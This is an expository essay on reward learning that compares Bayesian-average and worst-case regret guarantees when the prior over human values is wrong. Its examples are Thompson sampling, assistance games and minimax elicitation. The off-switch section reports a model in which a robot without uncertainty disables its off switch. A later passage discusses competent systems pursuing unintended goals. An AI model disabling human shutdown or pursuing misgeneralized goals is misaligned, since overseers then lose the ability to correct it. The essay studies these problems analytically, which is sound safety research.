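# What Bayesian-average guarantees promise when the prior over human values is wrong

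## Averaged and worst-case promises about learned values

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers what people want from what they do, choose or say, and then acts on that inference. Its designers cannot know beforehand whose values the system will encounter, but they can state two kinds of guarantee about its performance. A Bayesian-average guarantee limits the system's average loss over many candidate descriptions of human values, using weights the designer supplies. A worst-case guarantee limits the loss under every candidate, without using weights. Because the weights are a guess, it matters how much of the Bayesian-average guarantee still holds when they are wrong.

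### Learning what a person wants

In chess, a designer can write the goal down as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Few other human goals are so easy to put into numbers. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, illustrates the problem with King Midas, whose genie grants his wish exactly as worded, turning his food and his daughter to gold. A genie who allowed for doubt about the king's meaning could have asked first whether he wanted his food turned to gold too.

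*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot's uncertainty about human values as a game, which later papers mostly call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter, θ, that only the person can see. The robot starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of θ, and the person knows that prior too.

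In their small example, θ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the person prefers paperclips to staples, so that p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. The person first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Ninety paperclips are worth 90θ, and the mixed batch is worth 50 whatever θ is, so a robot that maximises expected reward makes only paperclips once its average estimate of θ passes 5/9.

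Each θ is a value hypothesis, one candidate description of what the person wants. The stated prior is the set of probabilities the designer assigns to the value hypotheses before the system sees any data. In the office example, a designer could read the whole prior on one page. *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about 10^400 possible goals, drawn from a predefined distribution. That is too many for anyone to inspect one at a time, so the designer picks a formula and accepts the probabilities it produces.

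Human choices then serve as evidence. In the model that Van Roy describes, a person compares two courses of events, and the probability of choosing the first is σ(d), where d is its total reward minus the total reward of the second and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d). Bayes' rule combines these probabilities with the prior:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × P(observed choices | θ)

Suppose the chosen option scores 2 points higher than the alternative under one hypothesis and 2 points lower under another. The choice had probability 0.88 under the first hypothesis and 0.12 under the second, so observing it once multiplies the odds of the first against the second by about 7.4.

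The last component is a policy, a rule that turns the posterior into actions. The simplest policy takes the action with the highest expected reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also allows for a risk-averse objective based on the average over the worst fraction of cases. Thompson sampling, an old and popular method, draws one hypothesis from the current posterior and acts as if it were true. As Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) explain in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, this is appealing because the remaining uncertainty makes the system occasionally try different actions and learn about them, without having to solve an intractable planning problem.

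### One quantity, two quantifiers

Write V(θ, π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average when θ is the truth. The regret of π under θ is the shortfall from the best policy for that θ:

R(θ, π) = max over π′ of V(θ, π′) − V(θ, π)

V already averages over luck in the outcomes and over any coin-flipping inside the policy. It does not average over θ, which stays fixed. So for any policy there is a column of regrets, with one number for each value hypothesis, and the two guarantees differ only in how they reduce the column to a single figure. Bayesian regret is its average, with the stated prior p as weights:

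BR(π) = Σ over θ of p(θ) × R(θ, π)

Worst-case regret is its largest entry, over some given set Θ of hypotheses:

WR(π) = max over θ in Θ of R(θ, π)

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) defines Bayesian regret (BR) as the expectation and worst-case regret (WR) as the supremum of the same function. An average can't exceed the largest value, so a bound on WR also bounds BR for every prior over the same set. A bound on BR does not imply the same bound on WR. If BR is at most 5, a hypothesis with weight 0.001 may still have a regret of 5,000. Under mild conditions, however, the lowest WR that any policy can reach equals the lowest BR under the least favourable prior.

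Either measure can be applied to any kind of algorithm. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, stresses that the performance of a method that uses a prior and Bayes' rule can be measured for a fixed truth or on average over the prior. Thompson sampling, for example, has theorems of both types.

Bubeck and Liu (2013) proved a typical averaged theorem in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*. They showed that, for any prior, the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling is at most 14√(nK) over n successive decisions among K actions with rewards between 0 and 1. With two actions and a million decisions, the bound is about 19,800, or 0.02 per decision.

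In the theorem, "any prior" means any distribution that both generates the truth and serves as the algorithm's prior, so changing the prior changes both together. The same goes for the strongest recent result. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) proves that the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling for tasks with many steps grows at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, under arbitrary priors. The proof starts from the fact that, given the data so far, the true model and the sampled model have the same probability distribution. The best achievable value is therefore the same on average in both, and it cancels out of the regret. This leaves the gap between what the chosen policy would earn in the sampled model and what it earns in the true one, which narrows with more data. When the truth comes from a different distribution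 than the prior, the true and sampled models no longer have matching distributions, and the cancellation fails.

*On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) describes an extreme case in which the prior puts all its weight on one hypothesis. Thompson sampling then plays the best action for that hypothesis forever, and its Bayesian regret is zero whatever the person actually wants. Even when the prior is correct, a guarantee in expectation over it still permits hard individual problems on which the algorithm learns slowly, as Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*.

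### To act or to ask

To illustrate the difference, suppose a system has prepared a plan for someone, such as reorganising all their files. It can carry out the plan now or ask first. The designer has considered three hypotheses about the person's values. Under A, the person wants the plan. Under B, the plan is mildly unwelcome. Under C, it is a catastrophe, perhaps because it destroys something irreplaceable.

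| Value hypothesis | Stated prior | Regret of acting | Regret of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: plan wanted | 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| B: plan mildly unwanted | 0.04999 | 10 | 0 |
| C: plan catastrophic | 0.00001 | 10,000 | 0 |

Asking has a regret of 1 under A because the question delays something the person wanted anyway. Under B and C, asking is the system's best option, so its regret is 0 even though the question still takes up the person's time.

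The Bayesian regrets are:

BR(act) = 0.95 × 0 + 0.04999 × 10 + 0.00001 × 10,000 = 0.4999 + 0.1 ≈ 0.60

BR(ask) = 0.95 × 1 + 0.04999 × 0 + 0.00001 × 0 = 0.95

Judged by average regret, then, the system should act without asking. The worst-case regret is 10,000 for acting and 1 for asking, so by that measure it should ask. Both calculations are correct, and they use the same two columns of regrets. Thompson sampling falls between the two options but much closer to acting. It draws A and acts 95% of the time, and otherwise asks, so its Bayesian regret is about 0.62 and its expected regret is 9,500 if C is true.

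C contributes only 0.1 of the 0.60, so it might look like a detail. But let its weight be c, and take whatever it gains from B:

BR(act) = 10 × (0.05 − c) + 10,000 × c = 0.5 + 9,990c

Asking still has a Bayesian regret of 0.95. Acting becomes the worse choice once 9,990c exceeds 0.45, which happens when c passes about 0.000045, compared with 0.00001 in the stated prior. The decision therefore depends on whether the catastrophic hypothesis should be given a probability of 1 in 100,000 or about 4.5 in 100,000, and it's hard to see how a designer would defend one of those figures against the other. Even at the higher rate, C would be true of only about one person in 22,000.

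The regrets also depend on a judgement. Multiplying a reward function by ten preserves every preference between policies, a fact Van Roy uses when comparing reward functions, but it also multiplies the regret by ten. The entry of 10,000 therefore depends on a decision about how a loss under C compares with a delay under A. Both measures require that decision, but only the Bayesian one also requires the weights.

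### Ways for the prior to be wrong

"Misspecified prior" can refer to several situations, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Sometimes there is only one user, with one set of values, and the stated prior gave the true hypothesis very little weight. If C is true of this user, acting causes a loss of 10,000, even though 0.60 is still the correct average over A, B and C. Liu and Li study this case for Thompson sampling, holding the truth fixed and varying its prior weight. They remark that the definition of Bayesian regret essentially assumes a correct prior.

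Evidence often corrects a prior that gives the true values too little weight, but Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a case in which it can't do so in time. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the robot has to work out which of two shapes the person wants. It assumes that the person moves as if working alone. For the shape the person really wants, only a block at the side makes sense at the next move. For the other shape, a block at the side and a block on top are equally good. Seeing a block at the side therefore only doubles the odds of the true shape. If the robot began with probability 0.3 on the true shape, it ends with 0.46, which is below one half, and completes the wrong shape. A block on top would lower the probability of the true shape. Whenever the robot starts with more than two thirds of its belief on the wrong shape,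 the person has no move that prevents the mistake.

In other cases there are many users, and their values follow a different distribution from the stated prior that the algorithm uses. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) studies this mismatch and measures it by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Suppose that C is true of one user in 10,000, and B of correspondingly fewer. The total variation distance from the stated prior is only 0.00009, but the average regret over the real users is 0.499 + 1, or about 1.5, for acting and 0.95 for asking. A designer who relied on the stated prior would therefore have picked the wrong policy for this population.

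A third possibility is that the prior gives the truth no weight at all. The person might want a smaller version of the plan, which is neither A nor B nor C. Dai and colleagues define misspecification as the case where no candidate in the set gives the right distribution of outcomes for every action. Bayes' rule cannot correct this, because a prior of zero times any likelihood is zero, and more data only shift weight among A, B and C. Neither the sum that defines Bayesian regret nor the maximum that defines worst-case regret includes the missing hypothesis, so the figure of 1 for asking covers only A, B and C. Theorists usually rule the problem out by assumption. For example, Feng and Fu (2025) assume in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* that the true description is among the candidates, a condition called realizability.

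Writers on Bayesian learning say that a prior contains a grain of truth if it gives the true hypothesis some positive probability, however small. Over a long enough run that is generally sufficient, because data accumulate and the algorithm should settle on the best policy. Simchowitz and colleagues find this little comfort for short tasks, such as a news site that gets only a handful of chances to recommend an article before a new reader leaves. The system with the plan has even less time, because if it acts under C, its first decision does the damage.

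### When the prior is right and the inference is not

Bayes' rule also needs a choice model, which gives the probability of each choice under each set of values, and this model can be wrong even when every weight in the prior is right. Van Roy describes a 2017 experiment in which people compared short clips of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. People preferred clips in which the player was getting closer to the key, but under the choice model each preference reflected only the reward collected within the clip. The learned reward function therefore treated the top of the ladder as valuable in itself, and the trained policy climbed up there and stayed. Better prior weights would not obviously have helped, because the error was in the choice model.

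*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) includes other, more ordinary departures, such as people with circular preferences, which no single reward function can reproduce under the standard choice model, and groups of annotators who disagree with one another. Researchers disagree somewhat about how much harm a slightly wrong model of behaviour does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, can also construct such cases, but they identify assumptions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model.

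Asking first has this dependence too. The table lists a regret of 0 for asking under C on the assumption that the person reads the question and refuses, and that the system understands the refusal. If a busy person instead approves one request in a thousand without reading it, asking has an expected loss of 10 under C, relative to leaving the plan alone, and the limit of 1 no longer holds.

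## The case for averaging over the prior

People who defend averaging know that priors can be wrong, but they argue that a designer has to weigh the hypotheses against one another anyway. Deciding whether a system should act or ask requires some view of how seriously to take C, and stating a prior at least makes that view explicit, so other people can dispute it.

### Consistent choices imply a prior

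The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known argument for this position in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He began with a person's preferences between acts whose outcomes depend on something unknown, and proposed rules that reasonable preferences should obey. One rule is that the person can rank any two acts, and the ranking never runs in a circle. Another, the sure-thing principle, implies that someone who would prefer to ask a question if they knew the user cared about privacy, and would also prefer to ask it if they knew the user didn't, should ask it without finding out which is true. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey these and some more technical rules chooses as if maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution.

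In Savage's theory, the ranking of two acts does not depend on which other acts are available, but under worst-case regret it can. Suppose a system is preparing a document for someone who cares mainly about either speed or quality.

| Option | Value if speed matters | Value if quality matters |
|---|---|---|
| Quick draft | 10 | 0 |
| Careful draft | 6 | 3 |
| Outside editor | 0 | 8 |

If only the two drafts are available, the quick one has a worst-case regret of 3 and the careful one a worst-case regret of 4, so the system writes the quick draft. When the editor is also available, the worst-case regrets are 8 for the quick draft, 5 for the careful one and 10 for the editor, so the system switches to the careful draft because of an option it doesn't use. This switch can't happen if the system minimizes Bayesian regret. The editor adds 5 to the regret of both drafts if quality matters, so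 the difference between the drafts' Bayesian regrets stays the same under any prior.

A defender of worst-case regret can reply that missing out on the editor is a real loss, so the menu should matter. But even if we accept all of Savage's rules, they don't determine which probabilities to use, so a system can be consistent while giving C no weight.

### Admissible policies and their priors

Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory in the 1940s, arrived at priors without assuming anything about consistent preferences. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) describes his results and their later extensions. One policy dominates another if its expected loss is no higher under any hypothesis and is lower under at least one. A policy is admissible if no policy dominates it, and it is a Bayes policy if it has the lowest average loss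 under some prior.

With finitely many hypotheses and finite losses, every admissible policy is a Bayes policy. Conversely, a Bayes policy is admissible if its prior gives every hypothesis some weight.

The proof of the first half is geometric. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its regrets under A, B and C. Since a system can randomize between policies, the points form a convex set. An admissible policy lies on the part of the boundary that faces the origin, where a plane can touch the set without cutting through it. The tilt of the plane gives a weight for each coordinate, and these weights, rescaled to add to 1, are the prior.

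For example, take a policy with regrets of 0.6 under A, 6 under B and 6,000 under C. Acting has higher regret under B and C, and asking has higher regret under A, so neither dominates this policy. But a fair coin flip between acting and asking has regrets of 0.5, 5 and 5,000, which are lower under all three hypotheses, so no prior makes the original policy the best choice.

Asking has the lower worst-case regret. It is also admissible, so it must be a Bayes policy for some prior, and the earlier calculation found priors that favour it. A designer who asks because of the worst case therefore behaves like a Bayesian who gives C a slightly higher probability.

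With infinitely many hypotheses, admissible policies and Bayes policies match less closely. Wald's result requires the set of hypotheses to be compact (roughly, bounded and with no missing edges) and the losses to vary smoothly. Under other conditions, every admissible policy is at least a limit of Bayes policies. For example, the sample mean is an admissible estimate of the centre of a normal distribution, but no prior makes it optimal. It is the limit of the estimates from wider and wider normal priors. However, Charles Stein showed that such a limit may not be admissible when there are several means to estimate at once.

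Duanmu and Roy recover an exact match by letting priors assign infinitely small probabilities. They prove that a policy is infinitely close to optimal for some such prior if and only if no rival beats it by a fixed margin under every hypothesis. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) gives a corresponding condition for admissibility itself.

Admissibility is a weak requirement, though. Acting without asking is admissible, even though it loses 10,000 if C is true. Wald's theorem starts from a policy and shows that there is a prior under which that policy is optimal, but that prior may be unrelated to the values of the people the system serves.

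### How Thompson sampling keeps its average regret low

Savage and Wald give reasons to have a prior but don't calculate how much a system that uses one will lose. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, calculate this loss from how much the system has left to learn.

Their system chooses among K actions in each of T rounds, with rewards in a range of width 1. Let A* be the best action, which the system doesn't know. Its entropy under the prior is

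H = −Σ over a of P(A* = a) × ln P(A* = a)

The entropy of the best action, A*, is 0 when the system is sure which action is best, and ln K when all K are equally likely. For round t, let r be the expected regret given everything seen so far, and let I be the expected information gain, which is the expected reduction in the entropy of A* from that round. The information ratio is r²/I. When this ratio is small, the system makes choices with high expected regret only when it expects to learn a lot from them.

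The first half of the proof bounds this ratio. Let q(a) be the posterior probability that action a is best. Thompson sampling also chooses a with probability q(a). Write g(a, b) for the change in the expected reward of a on learning that b is the best action. The best action and the chosen action have the same probabilities, so the regret reduces to

r = Σ over a of q(a) × g(a, a)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, r² is at most K times the sum of q(a)² × g(a, a)². Including every pair of actions can only make the sum larger, so

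r² ≤ K × Σ over a and b of q(a) × q(b) × g(a, b)²

Pinsker's inequality implies that a shift of g in expected reward requires at least 2g² of information. The double sum is therefore at most I/2, and the information ratio is at most K/2.

The second half adds up the rounds. Each r is at most √(K × I/2), and a second use of Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the sum of the square roots of I by √(T × total information). On average, the system can't gain more information about A* than it lacked at the start, so the total is at most H. Hence

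Bayesian regret ≤ √(½ × K × H × T)

Over a million rounds with two actions equally likely to be best, Russo and Van Roy's bound is about 833, compared with 19,800 from Bubeck and Liu's formula. Bubeck and Liu point out that for some priors no algorithm can get below √(nK)/20, or about 71 here, so room for improvement is limited. If the prior instead gives one action a 99% chance of being best, H falls from 0.69 to 0.056 and Russo and Van Roy's bound falls to about 237.

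The proof relies on a correct prior in two places. First, it uses q(a) as both the chance that the system picks a and the chance that a is best, and these differ when the prior is wrong. Second, its limit on total information is an average over data that the prior would generate. In the 99% example, finding out that the unlikely action is best takes ln 100, or about 4.6, units of information, while the average limit is 0.056. A designer can lower the bound by stating a more confident prior, without knowing anything more about the person.

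More recent theorems also assume a correct prior. Afshar, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Bayesian Online Model Selection*, prove an averaged bound for a system that chooses among several learning algorithms, and access to the correct prior is one of their two stated assumptions. They also tested a system whose own prior was wrong, and found that having at least one algorithm with a correct prior to choose from helped it recover.

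### Vague priors and small numbers of mistakes

A designer who doubts the prior can make it vaguer, spreading the weight over a wider range of values. Earlier bounds made this look expensive. Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy (2026), in *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*, show that the cost is much lower than it seemed, at least when the reward is a weighted sum of d features plus normally distributed noise, and the prior over the weights is normal too. Up to logarithmic factors, they bound the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling by

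σ × d × √T + d × r × √V

Here σ is the size of the noise, r is the greatest length of an action's feature vector, and V is the sum of the prior variances. In the earlier bound, the second term also grew with √T. With ten features, σ = r = 1, V = 10,000 and a million rounds, the old bound is about 1,010,000 and the new one about 11,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. A vaguer prior therefore adds a loss only once, at the start, and Zhu and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid this loss.

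This is good news for someone who worries about having been too confident. But the 11,000 is still an average over the vague prior, and the proof begins with the same cancellation between the true and sampled models as Goo and Hong's proof. The initial loss comes from poor choices, and in this example a very bad one adds about 100. Whether a person can tolerate a few of those depends on what the system is doing.

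In *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes*, Sellke and Valiant (2026) count a mistake whenever the system doesn't pick the best action. They prove that Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes, on average over the prior, as any other policy. The proof came from an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and confirms a conjecture from 2014. In a single round of the act-or-ask example, always acting is a mistake 5% of the time. Thompson sampling makes a mistake whenever the best action under its sample differs from the true best action, which has probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, nearly twice as often.

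The theorem applies to any prior under which the actions are independent, so that trying one reveals nothing about the others. Human values rarely meet this condition. Someone who objects to losing one old photograph, for example, probably objects to losing the rest. Counting mistakes also gives a delay under A the same weight as a disaster under C.

### A person who knows the answer

In these theorems the system learns by trying things and observing rewards. When the unknown is what a person wants, that person can help the system learn it. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) argues that any goal a designer writes down is likely to be incomplete, and that more capable systems will be better at exploiting the gap between the written goal and the intended one. He wants systems to stay uncertain about the intended goal and respond to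 that uncertainty.

Assistance games put this into mathematics. In the original model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best joint policy, one for the person and one for the robot, maximises expected total reward under the prior on θ. In the notation used earlier,

BR(π) = Σ over θ of p(θ) × (best value under θ) − Σ over θ of p(θ) × V(θ, π)

No policy can change the first sum, so the best joint policy is also the one with the lowest Bayesian regret. Success in an assistance game therefore means doing well on average over the prior.

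The joint policy can include teaching. In the office example, suppose that every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely and the person's first two items can be two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Someone with θ = 0.52 slightly prefers paperclips. If they make two, the robot adds 90 more, and the 92 paperclips are worth 47.8. If they make one of each, they lose 0.04 on the first two items, but a robot that interprets this choice correctly makes 50 of each, and the total value is 51. The joint policy does better if the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55 than if they always make their favourite item.

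Teaching can also correct a prior. Lazarski and Fisac show that the person can correct even the badly mistaken robot in their block-building example, provided the robot treats the person's moves as deliberate hints. In the class of games they study, the person can convey any goal whatever the robot believed at first, as long as the goal is on the robot's list and the robot has the right idea of how people give hints.

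Assistance games are hard to solve. The original method turns the game into a planning problem for one agent with a hidden state, but the number of actions grows exponentially with the number of possible θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes an exponential factor by using the fact that the person knows everything relevant. Its method also works when the person isn't perfectly rational.

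### Why an uncertain robot lets people switch it off

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) contains the assistance-game result that bears most directly on safety. A robot has a plan worth U to a person, where U may be negative. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can carry out the plan, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the plan and let the person decide.

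Carrying out the plan is worth E[U] on average. A rational person allows it when U is positive and otherwise switches the robot off, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The robot's incentive to defer is the difference between this and its best alternative:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, Δ can't be negative. When E[U] is positive, Δ equals the average loss the person would prevent. Δ is strictly positive whenever U could be either positive or negative under the robot's prior. For example, if U is 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, acting is worth 7 on average and deferring is worth 9, so Δ is 2.

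More uncertainty strengthens the incentive. For a normal distribution with mean 1, Δ is about 0.08 when the standard deviation is 1 and about 0.40 when it is 2. So a robot that maximises an average over the prior has an incentive to keep the off switch working even without a separate rule requiring it.

Deferring causes no loss in this game. In the act-or-ask example, however, asking prevents an average loss of 0.60 but causes an average loss of 0.95 through delay, so the same reasoning favors acting without asking. The incentive to defer also disappears if the robot's prior assigns probability 1 to U being positive.

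The value of deferring also depends on the person's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. Suppose the robot is certain that U = 1 and the person allows such a plan 73% of the time. Deferring is then worth 0.73 and acting is worth 1. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds, in a model where the person sends a signal about their preferences, that a robot without uncertainty will disable its off switch if the person is only boundedly rational. Uncertainty is necessary in that case, but it may not be enough, especially if the robot has the wrong model of how the person decides.

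### Building houses with an uncertain assistant

For years researchers could solve assistance games only with around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* used a version of the video game Minecraft in which a person builds a house and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 1,100 positions, each holding one of ten block types (including air), and every correct placement or removal earns one point.

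PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, failed at this. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. *AssistanceZero* separates working out the goal from deciding what to do, and it never lists the 10^400 possible houses. A neural network predicts the block type at each position and the person's next action. A tree search like the one AlphaZero used for chess and Go then uses those predictions to plan.

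In simulation, a model of a human builder needed 245 actions alone and 179 with *AssistanceZero*, which built about a quarter of the house. With an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, it needed 241. Real participants then built the same house alone, with each of the two assistants and with an expert human helper, in random order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave *AssistanceZero* 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human helper 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with *AssistanceZero* than alone. Participants liked how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others.

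This is good evidence that a system can act sensibly while uncertain among an enormous number of goals. It is weaker evidence about how a system acts when its prior is wrong. The test houses were new to the assistant, but they came from the same collection as the training houses, so the prior was about right by design. A harder test would have included participants who wanted to build something other than a house, such as a bridge.

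### A test that good algorithms should pass

The prior in *AssistanceZero* was implicit in the collection of houses, not written down as a formula. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, thinks something similar holds much more widely. She claims that any reasonable reinforcement-learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit for some natural prior. She thinks this includes deep reinforcement learning, and that theorists just don't yet know how to describe the prior or how fast the regret falls.

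The claim is plausible as a necessary condition. It would be odd to call an algorithm reasonable if its average regret per decision stayed above some fixed level under every natural prior. Under any sensible description of the people it might serve, its decisions would keep falling short by at least that much on average, no matter how long it had to learn.

Passing the test proves much less. A policy that always acts has zero regret under a prior that puts all its weight on A, so only the requirement that the prior be natural rules it out, and researchers have no agreed definition of a natural prior. An algorithm can also pass under one natural prior and then be used with people whose values follow another. Kosoy doesn't treat the condition as sufficient for safety, and part of her research is about irreversible mistakes. An average over a long run can hide such a mistake. If a system loses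 10,000 on its first decision and then makes a million perfect ones, its average regret is about 0.01 per decision, and that average keeps falling as the perfect decisions continue.

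## The case for a bound that holds for every possible set of values

Supporters of worst-case bounds worry most about the mistakes that an average can hide. In the act-or-ask example, asking has a regret of at most 1 for every user, including the rare user whose values match C, so a designer can rely on that limit without first estimating how probable C is.

### Failures too rare to lower an average

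Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that powerful machine learning systems could quickly do irreversible damage when they fail. Good average performance over the training situations is then too weak a guarantee, because it allows a catastrophe that is rare in training or that happens only in situations the training left out. He wants systems without even a small probability of failing too badly. In the 2022 AXRP podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler credits Christiano with dividing the alignment problem into judging a system's actions well enough to train it and avoiding catastrophes.

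Christiano, though, thinks it is neither necessary nor possible to rule out every failure that happens because a system meets something new and doesn't know what to do. He wants to rule out only failures in which the system stays competent but works towards an unintended goal. Even this looked hard to him in 2018, and he named the difficulty as one of the most likely reasons why aligning systems built with roughly existing techniques might turn out to be impossible.

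*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a small version of this failure. A simulated mouse searches mazes for cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner during training. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in one maze in 1,000, each maze is worth at most 1, and training stops when the average value is within 0.001 of the best possible. A mouse that always runs to the corner can meet this standard. If the cheese is somewhere else in every later maze, the mouse can fail in all of them.

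Now suppose that training minimises regret in the worst maze instead. An imaginary adversary looks for the maze where the mouse does worst, and finds one with the cheese away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average value for any mixture of mazes from the set. The proof relies on the mouse being able to see the maze, so that a single policy could be optimal in all of them and the lowest worst-case regret is zero. A system that can't see a person's values has no such policy, because none has zero regret under both A and C.

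In their experiments, ordinary training on a fixed mixture produced corner-seeking mice until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese outside the corner. All the regret-based methods they tried in this maze avoided the problem when only 1% did, but most failed when such mazes became rarer. In a harder game with keys and chests, one method that had to estimate regret from samples did worse than ordinary training. The theorem also assumes a reliable reward signal in the rare mazes, and a system that is unsure what a person wants doesn't have such a signal.

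### Minimax regret for uncertain rewards

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply worst-case regret to uncertainty about the reward function. In a Markov decision process, a system moves between states by taking actions, and receives a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. They assume that the designer knows how actions change the state, but knows only that the reward function r lies in some set 𝓡. Upper and lower limits on each r(s, a) would define one such set.

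Their definition has three stages. The first two are familiar: the regret of a policy π under one reward function, and its worst-case regret WR(π) over all of 𝓡. The second amounts to letting an adversary who has seen π pick the reward function. In the third stage, the designer picks the policy that leaves the adversary the least to exploit:

MMR = min over π of WR(π)

This quantity is the minimax regret. If it is 5, no policy can beat the chosen one by more than 5 on average, whichever reward function in the set is true. Savage suggested this criterion, though he didn't endorse it.

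The reward function r that the adversary chooses is called the witness. It describes a person the system might be serving, and the best policy for that r is what the system should have done for them. Witnesses also make it possible to compute the minimax optimal policy. A computer finds the best policy against a short list of witnesses, then searches the whole set of reward functions for one that gives this policy more regret than any witness on the list. It adds that function to the list and repeats until the search finds nothing worse, at which point the policy is minimax optimal.

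In *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, Oh and Kim (2012) note that finding the minimax policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. They save time by examining only policies that are optimal for some reward function in the set. Their algorithm lists these policies orders of magnitude faster than an earlier one, but the list can be very long.

### Questions that shrink the set

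A large minimax regret means that the system has too little information about the person, so Regan and Boutilier have it ask questions. Each question has the form "Is r(s, a) at least b?", with b halfway between the current limits, so either answer cuts the interval in half. Because people find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, the system can pose the same question as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble.

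The difficult part is choosing which reward to ask about. One rule picks the reward with the widest interval. Another weights each interval by how often the current policy, or the best policy for the witness, takes the action in the state where that reward applies. If neither policy ever collects a reward, learning its size can't reduce the regret between them.

Regan and Boutilier tested both rules on 20 random problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. With the weighted rule, minimax regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The policy was already close to optimal after fewer than 50, and the remaining questions served to prove it optimal. This proof left most of the uncertainty about the person's rewards unresolved. When the questions ended, the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length, compared with 15.6% under the widest-interval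 rule.

They then tried a problem in which two servers share three units of computing resources, with 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the combinations. When they used the same rule with policies that maximise the worst-case value instead of minimising the worst-case regret, the questions covered 68% of the combinations and the resulting policies were worse.

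These results support the claim that a system can do without a prior if it can ask enough questions. According to *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012), such a system can stop when minimax regret is acceptable or further questions would be too burdensome. However, the simulated users in these tests always answered correctly. If a real person gives one wrong answer, the system removes their true reward function from the set, and later questions about other rewards won't restore it. A Bayesian system that allows for errors would only lower that function's probability. Regan and Boutilier list noisy answers as a problem for future work.

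### The least favourable prior

Worst-case regret doesn't use a prior, but the minimax theorem connects it to one. Imagine a game in which a designer chooses a policy π and an opponent, usually called nature, chooses a prior q over the value hypotheses. The designer wants the Bayesian regret BR(π, q) to be small and nature wants it to be large. Under the theorem's conditions,

min over π of max over q of BR(π, q) = max over q of min over π of BR(π, q)

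The left side is the minimax regret, because nature chooses the prior after the policy is fixed and can put all the weight on the hypothesis where that policy has the most regret. On the right, the designer knows the prior and chooses the best policy for it. The least favourable prior is the one that makes the regret of this best policy as large as possible.

The designer can randomise between policies, so moving second makes no difference here, although it usually helps in a game. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* proves the simplest version of this result, for problems with finitely many possible outcomes. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019) prove it for a broad class of repeated decisions in which the system may receive only indirect signals about its losses, requiring only that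 the number of actions be finite. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) gives a similar result for a general class of learning problems and says it should hold under far weaker conditions than the ones it uses.

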